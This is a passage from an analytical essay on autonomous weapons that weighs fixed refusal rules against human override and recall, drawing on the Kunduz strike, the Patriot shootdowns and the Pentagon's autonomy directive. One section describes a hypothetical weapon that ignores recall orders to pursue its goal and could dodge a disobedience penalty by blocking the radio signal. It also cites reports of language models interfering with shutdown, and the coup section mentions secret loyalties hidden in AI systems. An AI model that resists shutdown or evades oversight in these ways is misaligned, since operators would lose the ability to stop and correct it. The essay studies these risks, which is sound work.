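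With the override, the commander and a second officer can destroy the guns, which is the right result. They could also destroy a real hospital if both were mistaken. At Kunduz, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to its headquarters shortly before firing. Staff there had the no-strike list but did not notice the match. A second person is a limited safeguard, though an explicit warning that the target was a hospital might have prevented the Kunduz strike.

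Arkin's prohibitions are not quite unalterable, because operators can override a rule for a particular case. Changing the laws of war in the robot's long-term memory requires what he calls "two-key permission". A commander therefore needs only one colleague's help to break the rules, though doing so leaves a trace.

The override also depends on the command link. If the enemy jams the link, nobody can lift the drone's refusal during the mission. If the enemy can forge orders, it may be able to forge both approvals. A designer who wants to protect the rule from hijackers therefore has a reason to leave out the override that forces an attack and keep only the red button.

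### A weapon that only refuses

Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz, two Australian defence researchers, propose a much more limited design, which they call a "minimally just" weapon. A human chooses the target, and the weapon will not strike if it detects anything on a short list that includes protected symbols and locations, signs of surrender (including electronic beacons), and people who are out of the fight, such as the wounded. It has no governor to work out what an attack requires or how much harm is proportionate. Galliott and Scholz want the constraints "hard-coded rather than soft-coded", which makes their design much closer to an unalterable directive than Arkin's is.

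A short list requires less interpretation. Arkin's governor has to estimate casualties and weigh them against military importance, and people disagree about how to do that. Checking whether a roof carries a red cross is easier, and designers could add that check to existing guided weapons. Galliott complains that fears about speculative AI have held back such improvements, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, the University of Oxford's summary of his article.

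A weapon this simple misses a good deal. The family in the farmhouse from the earlier example displays no protected symbol, so a minimally just drone might well attack the tank in their yard.

The robot would also refuse to attack the false hospital, and no one could change that during the mission. The guns would keep firing until the commander destroyed them another way. He probably could, since most armies will own ordinary shells and bombs for a long time. Those weapons make the mistaken refusal less harmful, but they also make the rule less useful against a commander who means to hit a real hospital. Unless most of an army's weapons follow the rule, it will prevent accidents much more reliably than crimes, though preventing accidents such as Kunduz is still a good enough reason to want it.

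### When the danger is the chain of command

Two proposals from 2025 address deliberate wrongdoing involving AI systems that could take over the work of many people. In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors worry about "AI henchmen" that would be perfectly loyal to their principals and willing to break the law for them. They argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse illegal orders, and that the law should place duties directly on the agents. The article is mainly about software that does the computer work of human experts, so in a war it would apply most naturally to an agent that plans strikes or passes on orders.

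Earlier work on this idea assumed that programmers would translate a few laws into code, as Arkin's team did. O'Keefe and his co-authors point out that modern language models can read laws in their original wording and reason about how they apply. This helps with the false hospital, because an agent that had read the Geneva Conventions could work out that a painted cross does not protect a gun position. It could ask the commander for his evidence and then help him plan the strike.

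An agent that can accept good reasons for an exception to a rule can also be deceived by false ones. A commander who wanted to bomb a working hospital could give it invented reports of artillery inside. The hard-coded weapon would refuse the order because its rule doesn't depend on reports. Letting a machine learn more about the exceptions to a rule therefore reduces the number of lawful orders it refuses, but gives a dishonest commander more ways to get around the rule. Which effect matters more depends on whether honest mistakes by the machine or lies by its commanders are more common, and there isn't much evidence on either for weapons of this kind.

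*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that anyone staging a coup has so far needed many people to cooperate, some of whom may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners failed to take control partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow. A leader with an army of obedient machines would not need such troops. The paper therefore recommends that military AI follow the law and refuse to assist a coup. It also recommends spreading control over such systems among several people, so that no small group can direct them all.

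A rule against coups would not affect the case of the false hospital if the guns belonged to a foreign enemy. If they belonged instead to troops defending an elected government, and the commander had joined a plot against it, the drone should refuse to attack, but its camera would show the same building and the same guns. Applying the rule would require identifying who lawfully commands the armed forces, and in a coup both sides usually claim to. A designer could choose a cruder rule, such as one that blocks attacks inside the country's own borders unless several separate authorities approve. But that would seriously hinder defense against an invasion, when a country most needs its weapons at home.

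The case for rules that no commander can change also assumes that someone trustworthy wrote them and that independent people inspected them before they were locked. If commanders cannot alter a weapon's rules, they cannot remove a bad one. Davidson and his co-authors warn of secret loyalties, which someone involved in building an AI system could hide inside it to make it serve him later. Protection against tampering would also preserve those hidden instructions.

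### Errors that the rule preserves

Rules written in good faith can still contain mistakes. One prohibition in Arkin's demonstration, with wording from article 18 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, states that civilian hospitals "may in no circumstances" be the object of attack. Article 19 adds an exception that the demonstration's rule omits: a hospital can lose its protection if someone uses it to harm the enemy, though normally only after a warning and a reasonable time to comply. If the enemy had put its guns in a working hospital, a drone with this rule would not attack even after the patients had left and the enemy had ignored a warning.

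In a prototype, someone can correct a mistake in a rule by editing its text. If the rule is hard to change in the field, the mistake remains until the manufacturer or the ministry rewrites it. Such a rule is also hard to reconcile with the American requirement that weapons be quickly reprogrammable.

Recognition errors are probably more frequent than drafting errors. Suppose an army orders 100,000 strikes, and 100 of the targets are hospitals. The software recognises 95 per cent of hospitals and mistakes 1 per cent of other targets for hospitals. It will block 95 strikes on hospitals and 999 strikes on other targets. Although the software classifies about 99 per cent of targets correctly, fewer than one in eleven of its refusals would be correct, because commanders seldom order attacks on hospitals.

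This could still be worthwhile. The army gives up between ten and eleven strikes for each hospital spared, and it may be able to carry out many of them with another weapon. But the false warnings are a problem for Arkin's override. Two officers who have learned from experience that more than nine warnings in ten are false will probably start to approve overrides without much thought, and may then approve a strike on a hospital. A fixed rule avoids this, but it also refuses all 999 lawful strikes.

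### Robots that refuse lawful orders

Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) discussed robots refusing orders before there were machines that might do so, in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report funded by the US Office of Naval Research. Following Arkin, they set the goal of a robot that would commit fewer unlawful acts than human soldiers do, which they thought a low standard, and did not expect a perfectly ethical one. Yet they also worried about a robot "refusing an otherwise-legitimate order", as well as about malfunctions and the capture or hacking of robots.

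Lin and colleagues imagine an officer who orders a robot to attack a house where insurgents are hiding. As far as the officer knows, the order is legitimate. The robot, whose sensors can see through walls, detects many children inside and refuses, because its rules require it to minimise civilian casualties. Lin and colleagues ask whether the officer or the robot should prevail, and who would be responsible for the consequences if the robot did not attack. They also point out that an army that lets robots refuse orders may find it harder to deny its soldiers the same freedom.

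The refusal looks right in their case, where the robot has the better information, and wrong in the case of the false hospital, where the commander does. It would be sensible to follow whichever side has better information, but neither can be sure at the time which side that is. A fixed rule settles the matter in advance in the robot's favour. That is reasonable for facts the robot can observe well from close by, such as a raised white flag, but less reasonable for facts that depend on intelligence it doesn't have, such as who has moved into a building since the doctors left.

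### How an enemy can use a known refusal

The enemy in the hospital example painted the cross because it expected attackers to respect the emblem. People have misused the emblem in this way against human soldiers too, but soldiers can grow suspicious and look again or ask for more information. If every drone of a certain type turns away from a red cross, an enemy can cheaply and reliably keep those drones away by painting one.

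In the illustrative army above, suppose the enemy paints crosses on one in ten of its positions, and the software recognises these as readily as real ones. Refusals would rise from about 1,100 to more than 10,000, but the drones would spare no additional hospitals. Commanders would soon want a weapon without the rule. Worse, they might stop trusting red crosses altogether, which would put real hospitals in greater danger than before.

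One possible remedy is a mark that is harder to fake. Many modern weapons strike from a distance, without anyone looking at the site, and their sensors may not pick up a painted cross or flag. *A next generation protective emblem* proposes an emblem that machines could detect on several frequencies. It also considers encryption and a way for the weapon to authenticate the signal, because an enemy might misuse the new emblem too.

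Authentication would defeat an enemy who can only paint a false cross, but it would not by itself defeat one who takes a genuine transmitter from a captured clinic and puts it beside his guns. Hospitals that have no transmitter, or whose transmitter has lost power, are another problem. If weapons ignore the painted cross at those hospitals, the new emblem has made them less safe. If weapons still respect it, the enemy can go on using paint.

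### When refusing is not the safer mistake

Defenders of fixed rules can accept most of these criticisms and still reply that a mistaken refusal is safer than a mistaken attack. The army can usually attack a gun position later, but nobody can bring back the patients of a bombed hospital. Under Arkin's test, adding a prohibition, however badly drafted, can only block attacks that the governor would otherwise release. Adding an obligation can cause an attack, and so can a mistake in a fixed mission order. The argument for making instructions unalterable is therefore much stronger for prohibitions than for orders to attack.

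But the defenders are comparing the refusal with a harmless pause, and in war the pause may not be harmless. If the guns in the false hospital are shelling a town and killing ten people an hour, a refusal that delays the strike by three hours leads to thirty more deaths. The commander would be right to want an override, and the people of the town would want him to have one. The defenders' reply works best when the strike can wait or another weapon is available.

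The argument is weaker still for defensive weapons. An interceptor that mistakes an incoming missile for a protected aircraft will let it through, and there may be no time for a second attempt. A missile that turns away from a hospital in mid-flight poses a different problem. It may hit nearby houses unless it has a safe place to crash or can disarm itself.

Refusal can also favour one side in a coup. A drone that will not fire on its own country's troops denies a weapon to both the plotters and the elected government. If the plotters already hold the capital and have soldiers who will obey them, machines that refuse everybody's orders leave the plotters in charge.

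## The case for keeping the power to stop and recall

A built-in rule only helps in situations that its designers foresaw. An operator who can recall a weapon can also respond to unforeseen problems, such as a change in the facts since launch, a mistake by the machine, or an order that was wrong from the start.

The circumstances that justified an attack can change after launch. A family may return to a targeted farmhouse, the crew of a targeted tank may surrender, or two governments may agree to a ceasefire while the drone is still in the air. Such changes are more likely during the flight of a munition that circles for hours than during that of a missile that arrives in thirty seconds.

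Machines fail in ways that testing misses. When eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, their onboard computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, points out that everyone knew about the date line, but no test had revealed what the software would do when the aircraft crossed it.

An order can also rest on bad information. On 17 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, two American F-15Es set out to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia, using coordinates from the air operations centre. One launched an AGM-130, which a crew member steers from the aircraft using video from the weapon's nose camera. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steering the weapon diverted it into an empty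 field several hundred metres away. The crew's tape later showed the outline of a Serbian Orthodox church and no identifiable radar.

Scharre uses this case to separate three jobs that the crew did at once: guiding the weapon, judging whether the target justified the harm, and standing ready to stop the attack if something was wrong. A machine can take over the guiding and leave the other two jobs to people. A satellite-guided bomb needs no steering from its crew, but they can still abort the attack if the bomb has a data link and they can see the target just before impact. An air force can therefore have a machine's accuracy without giving up recall, at least where the link works as well as it did over Serbia.

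### The duty to cancel an attack

The law of war makes some of these reasons into duties. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty as customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

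If the operator sees the family in the farmyard and the harm to them would now be excessive, the treaty requires him to cancel the attack. He cannot do so if the drone has no receiver, so an army that buys such drones gives up in advance its ability to comply.

Defenders of these weapons can answer that the duty binds only people who are able to act. A gun crew who learn that a school bus has entered the target area cannot call back a shell they have already fired, but this does not make artillery unlawful. The British government took the same view when it ratified the protocol in 1998, stating that paragraph 2(b) extends only to those with the "authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. The Red Cross's version of the customary rule likewise requires each side to do "everything feasible". States have also applied the idea to long flights. In the 1990s American ships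 fired Tomahawk cruise missiles that could fly for more than an hour and that nobody could redirect after launch.

The defenders are probably right on the wording of paragraph 2(b) alone, which imposes a duty only when a problem "becomes apparent". But their reading would, oddly, let an army avoid this duty by building a weapon with neither a camera link nor a receiver, since its operators would never learn of the family and could do nothing if they did.

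Another part of Article 57 makes that escape harder. People who plan an attack must take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. If two drones would do the job equally well and only one has an abort function, a commander would have difficulty justifying the use of the other where civilians might wander into the area. He has a better excuse if enemy jamming would disable the abort function anyway, because what is feasible depends partly on military circumstances.

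The treaty therefore does not ban weapons that nobody can recall. Using them becomes harder to defend the longer they fly and the more civilians live nearby, unless the commander has set tight limits on the time and area of the attack.

The legal duty also covers fewer situations than the practical case for recall. Paragraph 2(b) does not require anyone to call off an attack on enemy soldiers because a ceasefire is an hour away, and it does not protect the attacker's own aircraft. A separate article protects soldiers who surrender.

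### How damage grows until someone intervenes

Scharre leaves the law aside and asks how much harm a faulty weapon could do before a person corrects it. He calls this its damage potential. It depends on how destructive each attack is, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long it takes a human to step in. He gives no formula, but a simple one captures the main relation:

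N = the smaller of M and r × t, rounded up

Here, N is the maximum number of wrong attacks, M is the number of attacks the weapon has ammunition for, r is the number of attacks it makes per hour, and t is the number of hours from the first wrong attack until someone stops the weapon.

In a hypothetical case, a fault makes an armed ground robot treat delivery vans as enemy vehicles. The robot attacks once every ten minutes and carries plenty of ammunition. If its operator stops it five minutes after the first wrong attack, it hits one van. If nobody can stop it and it runs for six hours, it could attack vans 36 times.

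Five minutes may be optimistic, because the operator has to notice a problem, identify it and send the order. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Scharre describes, the operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was shut and two hours and twenty minutes to discover that another had stuck open. A robot's operator who took two hours and twenty minutes would allow fourteen attacks. If the robot fired every five seconds, as a defensive gun might, even a five-minute response would allow sixty. Scharre compares such an operator to an inattentive passenger in a self-driving car at highway speed, for whom a steering wheel provides only "the illusion of control".

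Recall is also less useful against occasional mistakes. If the robot is wrong in one attack out of fifty, nearly half of its six-hour runs will contain no mistake, and an operator who sees a single bad attack might take it for bad luck. The power to stop a weapon mostly prevents it from repeating a mistake, and often comes too late to save the first victim.

A munition that destroys itself when it attacks, such as the Harpy, can hit at most one wrong target, so the number launched limits the number of wrong attacks. If an army launches forty with the same fault, they may make forty wrong attacks, four more than the robot. Scharre notes that each launch is a separate decision, so the crew can stop launching once they learn of the fault, but they may be unable to recall the munitions already in flight.

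The number of Harpies in the air at once depends on their endurance. If a crew launches four an hour and targets are scarce, most will stay up as long as they can. About ten would be in the air at once if each flew for two and a half hours, slightly less than the endurance Scharre gives, and thirty-six if each flew for the nine hours the manufacturer gives. The crew might also be slow to learn that anything was wrong, because the munitions send back no pictures.

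Scharre contrasts the Harpy with the HARM, an American anti-radar missile that stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. The HARM has little ability to search, so its crew has to fire it at a known or likely radar. With the same faulty seeker, it would be far less likely than a Harpy to find something it shouldn't hit, so a commander gives up much less by doing without recall.

A government may send armed drones that can return to base on patrol before it has decided to fight, whereas launching a Harpy already amounts to a decision to use force. An autonomous drone patrolling a border during a crisis might start a war by attacking an enemy radar that would be a legitimate target in wartime. Even a drone that attacks nothing can cause trouble if it stops responding. Scharre credits John Borrie, a disarmament researcher, with comparing such a drone to a mad guard dog that no longer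 obeys commands.

In a footnote, Scharre considers the security case for closing the command link. He thinks that choosing full autonomy out of fear of hacking "would be a strange choice". Closing the link might make an intrusion somewhat less likely, but each intrusion could do far more damage.

Suppose that closing the link cuts the chance of a fleet-wide intrusion from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but that an intrusion does three times as much damage without recall. Expected damage would then rise by 50 per cent. This assumes that the owner could still stop the weapons after an intruder got in. If the intruder could lock the owner out, recall would not reduce the damage, and closing the link would halve the expected damage. Scharre acknowledges elsewhere that one attack might both cause wrong engagements and stop operators from regaining control. His conclusion is therefore stronger for a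 stop function that an intruder cannot easily disable than for a link that carries every kind of order.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Scharre's main evidence from combat comes from the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, and the electronic system that should have identified it as friendly did not work. The battery needed human approval to fire, but the operator accepted the software's classification and approved the launch. An Army investigation later criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question".

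The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar, but nobody died. By then the Army had begun to keep its batteries on standby to stop them firing automatically. On 2 April a battery picked up what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, but the track was false and probably came from electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready", perhaps without realising that it was in an automatic firing mode, and it launched a missile. The missile hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators could not explain why it had homed in on that aircraft.

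These two aircraft accounted for 18 per cent of the Patriot's eleven engagements in the war. The error rate was still very low relative to the opportunities for error. The coalition had sixty batteries in the field and its aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. A weapon that attacks friendly aircraft in one of every 10,000 encounters might look safe to the officials who approve it, but it would make a hundred such attacks in a million encounters. Better testing can lower the rate, but Scharre doubts that it can ever remove the need for someone who can stop the weapon.

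He argues that people kept the mistakes from multiplying, but he does not claim that people prevent mistakes, since operators took part in both shootdowns. When the Patriots went wrong, their crews regained control and halted them. A fully autonomous version that nobody could halt might have kept shooting at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles.

That comparison is a thought experiment, and two shootdowns are too few to estimate how many more there would have been. Scharre thinks the second had a rare cause that is unlikely to recur. He bases his argument on the first, which is more worrying because Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

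The Patriot crews also had an advantage over distant drone operators. Scharre notes that people who supervise such defensive systems are on site, with wired controls, and can disable the weapon by hand. Nobody in Iraq recalled a missile in flight. The case is therefore stronger evidence for being able to stop a launcher from firing again than for putting a radio receiver on every munition.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

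American policy resembles Scharre's approach and comes close to requiring recall. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The table lists the parts of the 2023 version that bear most directly on stopping or correcting a weapon, and shows whether a weapon without a receiver could comply with them.

| Requirement | Could a weapon without a receiver meet it? |
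|---|---|
| Anti-tamper protection and cybersecurity suited to the consequences of interference | Yes, and closing the link may help |
| Clear procedures for operators to activate and deactivate system functions | Before launch, yes. The text does not specify that they must work afterwards |
| If the weapon cannot finish an engagement within the intended time, area and other limits, it must end the engagement or obtain further operator input | Yes, by ending the engagement itself |
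| Rapid reprogramming to correct unintended behaviour | Yes, between missions |
| For AI, the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour | Only if the weapon can detect its own fault, or someone can reach it another way |

The last requirement, which the directive takes from the department's ethical principles for AI, is the hardest for a closed design to meet. A timer could satisfy the rule about time limits by ending a Harpy's search after an hour. But a timer cannot detect that the munition has mistaken a weather radar for a military one, and the munition's own software probably cannot either, since it made the mistake.

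The reprogramming requirement mainly concerns fixed instructions. Before approving a new autonomous weapon, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered during operations. An instruction that commanders cannot lift might pass if the department's engineers can rewrite it, but probably not if it is burned permanently into the hardware.

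Even so, the directive does not require an override. Its definition of autonomous weapons includes, but is not limited to, those that "are designed to allow operators to override operation of the weapon system". A weapon that nobody can override also counts, and the department may build it. Commanders must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, but they might exercise that judgment entirely before launch.

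Under the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, the lack of an override mainly affects how many officials have to approve the weapon. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from a slightly different group of three before fielding. The directive exempts some supervised weapons from this review, including those that defend bases or crewed ships against incoming missiles, because their operators can step in. An autonomous weapon that hunts targets and cannot be overridden has to go through the review, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need.

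Homing torpedoes and fire-and-forget missiles avoid the review altogether, because they count as semi-autonomous even though nobody can call them back.

Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, similarly told reporters that the 2023 text "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) and Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, agree that the new version changed little of substance, but Kahn credits it with clearer policy and more transparent governance, while Human Rights Watch calls it an inadequate response to the dangers.

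The directive has never required a human operator to be in the loop, though officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon statement that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. That may accurately describe current practice. But as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, the 2012 version of the directive already defined an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator".

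The 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapons would not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version dropped this rule and mentions degraded communications only as a possible cause of failure.

The 2023 version no longer includes a plain instruction to designers about what a weapon should do by default when it loses contact. But a drone that starts choosing its own targets when it loses contact would still need approval from the senior officials, unless it fell under one of the other exemptions. Such a drone has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 version exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no such mode.

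Neither version would have saved the family in the farmyard. The operator had already selected the tank, so the old rule would have let the drone continue its attack after the link failed. Scharre would call even this default "fail-safe", because the drone attacks only targets that a person has approved. "Fail-dangerous" drones may also use limited force to defend themselves, and "fail-deadly" ones may attack new targets of opportunity. Even the safest of these three options can endanger people who arrive near an approved target after the link fails.

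### The overdue revision and the new targeting doctrine

The next version of the directive may be looser. NSPM-11 required the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September 2026. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls the update a rewrite and notes that an earlier order to accept AI models for "any lawful use" implied that the Pentagon would reassess its previous restraints. News coverage up to the start of December 2026 mentions no revised directive. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in the spring.

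That doctrine sets out how American forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved the latest revision in April 2026 without announcing it, but Bloomberg News obtained a copy and reported on it in June. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. The chapter predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

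The power to stop matters more when a person monitors attacks instead of starting them, because the machine's attacks then go ahead by default, even if the person is distracted. Without a working stop order, an attentive monitor cannot prevent them either. The passages that Bloomberg quoted do not make clear whether the monitor must be able to intervene, and a completely autonomous system might have no monitor at all.

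The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. It says that using AI requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. Under the doctrine, commanders remain responsible for compliance with the law of war whatever automated tools they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The chapter is a forecast, so it does not contradict that statement. It also does not replace the directive's reviews, which still apply to any autonomous weapon the department wants to field.

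### A machine that disregards the order

The case for recall has so far assumed that a weapon which receives a stop order will obey it. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, question this assumption with a hypothetical autonomous unit whose objective is to "defend at all costs". When the situation calms down, commanders recall it over a working communications link, but the unit treats the order as conflicting with its objective and keeps operating.

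Colijn and Podar discuss hypothetical systems and report no tests. Their argument applies to a machine that chooses its actions by how well they serve a goal. Suppose such a machine scores ten points for each attacker it stops and predicts three more attackers. Obeying a recall order would forfeit the thirty points it could score, so the machine will ignore the order unless something else in its design makes it obey, even if its scoring gives no value to staying switched on.

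A designer could subtract fifty points from a machine's score for disobeying a recall. If the machine earns ten points per attacker, this penalty is enough when it predicts three attackers, but when it predicts six, disobeying still scores ten points more than obeying. A much larger penalty would solve this problem but might create another. If the penalty applies only to orders the machine has received, the machine could avoid it by flying behind a hill that blocks the radio signal.

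In simpler weapons such as the Harpy, a stop order can work much like a switch, because the software does not weigh the mission against obedience. Designers of more capable weapons could keep the switch by connecting the stop order directly to the circuit that arms the warhead, where the mission-planning software cannot interfere with it. The weapon might still crash into something, but its warhead would not explode.

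Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, reported in 2025 that some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in artificial tests to finish their tasks. This makes the concern that AI systems might resist shutdown more plausible, but it is little evidence of how weapons would behave.

Colijn and Podar conclude that nobody can reliably control autonomous weapons. Their scenarios do not establish this for simple weapons, but they do undermine the assumption that an operator with a working link can always intervene. An army that relied on recall for a goal-directed weapon would have to test recall when obeying would interfere most with the weapon's goal, such as in the last seconds before a strike. Recalling a drone from a quiet patrol is a weak test because turning back barely affects its goal.

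## The case for settling control before launch

If an enemy can jam a recall order and a goal-directed machine might ignore one, a commander may do better to make the important decisions before launch. A fixed mission order can specify what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and under what conditions. Supporters of this approach accept that nobody may be able to recall the weapon, but they argue that it is still under human control because a human set its limits and it stays within them.

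Danks's go/no-go decision is a version of this. He told Increment that people sometimes call such a decision "meaningful human control", provided that the person can properly examine the weapon and its context first. His main concern is whether the person deploying a system can predict what it will do. Someone who orders a robot to clear a room of hostile forces doesn't know how it will move through the room or whom it will count as hostile. Danks therefore wants developers to tell users where a system will work and where it probably won't.

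### Control by design and the finger on the button

Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, find two kinds of control in the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. The first, control by design, is exercised before any engagement, as engineers build the weapon, lawyers review it and testers check that it behaves predictably. The second, a "finger on the button", is the power to stop an engagement already under way, which they compare to an insurance policy.

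One thought experiment involves two weapons that choose their own targets within limits people have set. Once those limits are set, nobody can override Weapon A. An operator can veto an attack by Weapon B, but has very little time to do so, and the directive gave no specific guidance on when to use the veto. If the operator doesn't have time to understand what is happening, people have no more control over B than over A, and both weapons depend entirely on what people did beforehand. This supports the middle view, since it shows that a formal power to terminate may be worth less than careful preparation.

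But an army may skip the preparation. Firlej and Taeihagh point out that officials could waive the 2012 directive's requirements for testing and human control in cases of "urgent military operational need", a phrase the directive did not define. They could not waive the legal review. Testing is also a weaker guarantee for software that keeps learning in use, because nobody can test everything it might later learn to do. This is a weakness in a theory that puts all the control at the beginning, since an army in serious trouble might field a weapon that nobody can stop and nobody has fully tested.

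Control by design also does little to determine how a weapon is used on a particular mission. Engineers and testers settle its capabilities, but someone still has to decide what it should do each time.

### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023), a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes an "advance control directive" for machines that will be out of contact, or that act too quickly or too slowly for a person to follow. She models it on the advance care directive in medicine, in which a patient who can still make decisions records which treatments she would want if she later became unable to decide. Devitt's less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship. She argues that a justified autonomous weapon ought to have such a directive, not that any particular weapon is justified.

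The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and people with operational experience. They would rehearse the mission in simulation at a speed that suits human thought. For instance, they would slow down a simulated defence against a cyber-attack so that people could consider each decision, and speed up a long undersea patrol so that nobody lost interest.

Devitt suggests nine kinds of content, and leaves the details to each country:

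- a description of the machine, including its vulnerabilities
- the terrain, weather and other conditions in which it may operate
- the types of mission it may carry out, and their parameters
- the legal and other rules that govern it
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for which functions, including the manufacturer and any subordinates nearby
- safety procedures
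- what to do with a damaged machine
- the records it must keep for review afterwards

The commander who prepares and signs the directive needs to know the machine thoroughly. More senior officers need a summary of its main decision points. Devitt suggests that the higher commander should accept ultimate responsibility for deploying it.

Signing the directive makes a commander responsible for what the machine later does only if his consent was good enough. A patient's directive has more legal weight if she was well informed and had discussed her choices repeatedly with medical experts, and misleading information can undermine it. Devitt applies similar conditions to commanders, who must choose freely, understand the likely consequences and be capable of judging them. A commander who meets these conditions is responsible for what the machine does under the directive, even if he is asleep at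 the time. Devitt compares this to a gardener who feels responsible for a harvest six months after planting. If a commander's superiors had concealed a known fault in the weapon to get his signature, his consent would not meet the conditions, and Devitt would not hold him morally responsible.

Devitt warns that the medical precedent, advance care directives, is discouraging. The directives have helped some patients, but plenty of evidence indicates that they often make no difference to the outcomes that matter. Decisions near the end of life change quickly with the patient's condition, and few conversations beforehand are deep enough to cover every possibility. She hopes that machines will be easier to plan for, because people can restrict what a machine does and it will not change its mind.

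A further difference between the two cases counts against the weapon. Doctors and relatives read a patient's directive at the bedside and work out how it applies to what has happened. When a drone is out of contact, no person can do this, so its software has to apply the commander's instructions to a farmyard the commander may never have imagined.

The patient also accepts a risk to herself, whereas the family in the farmyard has agreed to nothing. A related worry is that commanders risk too little when they sign. Devitt replies that they may suffer legal blame and psychological injury. Those risks might well make them careful, but a commander's consent can only make him answerable for an attack, not make it lawful.

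### Command in place of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use Devitt's phrase for a much looser arrangement. They start from "mission command", a philosophy that most Western armies profess, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them work out how. They want commanders to treat capable machines in roughly the same way. They would replace meaningful human control with meaningful human command because they think constant supervision gives up the speed of autonomous machines and relies on a communications link that the enemy can attack.

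The definitions come from Australian doctrine, in which command includes responsibility, authority and accountability, while control is a narrower authority over part of what subordinates do. The human would keep command and delegate much of the control.

Hepworth and colleagues' main illustration is a hypothetical unarmed robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to send him a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7 per cent, and the vehicle's message to the commander does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, because the mission's purpose is to save the soldier, and the commander later approves. Hepworth and colleagues regard this as mission command working as it should.

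It is hard to object when an ambulance reasons from the purpose of its mission. But suppose an armed drone has orders to hunt for a radar inside a square of empty country five kilometres across, and finds it 200 metres outside the square, next to a village. If the drone reasons as the ambulance did, it may well attack. Under Devitt's scheme it would leave the radar alone, because it can take only the actions that the directive authorises.

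Hepworth and colleagues could reply that the square is part of the commander's intent, and they do say that machines should use initiative only within set bounds. But their ambulance exceeded a limit the commander had stated explicitly. If nobody can recall the weapon, the commander needs to know before launch which limits it will treat as absolute. A drone could reasonably choose its own route across the square, but it should have no discretion over the boundary, the deadline or the type of target.

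The two proposals also differ in how much they rely on the command link. Devitt designed her directives for periods when people cannot intervene. Hepworth and colleagues list "communication, communication, and communication" among the requirements for mission command, and their ambulance reports to the commander whenever it can. Their proposal therefore suits a weapon with an unreliable link better than one built without a receiver.

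### Limits on the weapon, the place and the people

A directive's usefulness depends on the limits it sets. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, examines what such limits can achieve. Boulanin and colleagues consider an attack to begin when someone activates the weapon, because from then on it endangers anything in the area that fits its target description. The commander's assumptions therefore have to remain true for the whole flight.

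People can control a military robot in three ways. They can restrict the weapon itself by limiting its targets, effects, operating time and area, or by making it deactivate if something goes wrong. They can control its environment, for example by choosing a place without civilians or keeping civilians out. They can also supervise the weapon and intervene during the attack. People can arrange the first two before launch, though keeping civilians out may take continued work. The third requires a way to communicate with the weapon after launch.

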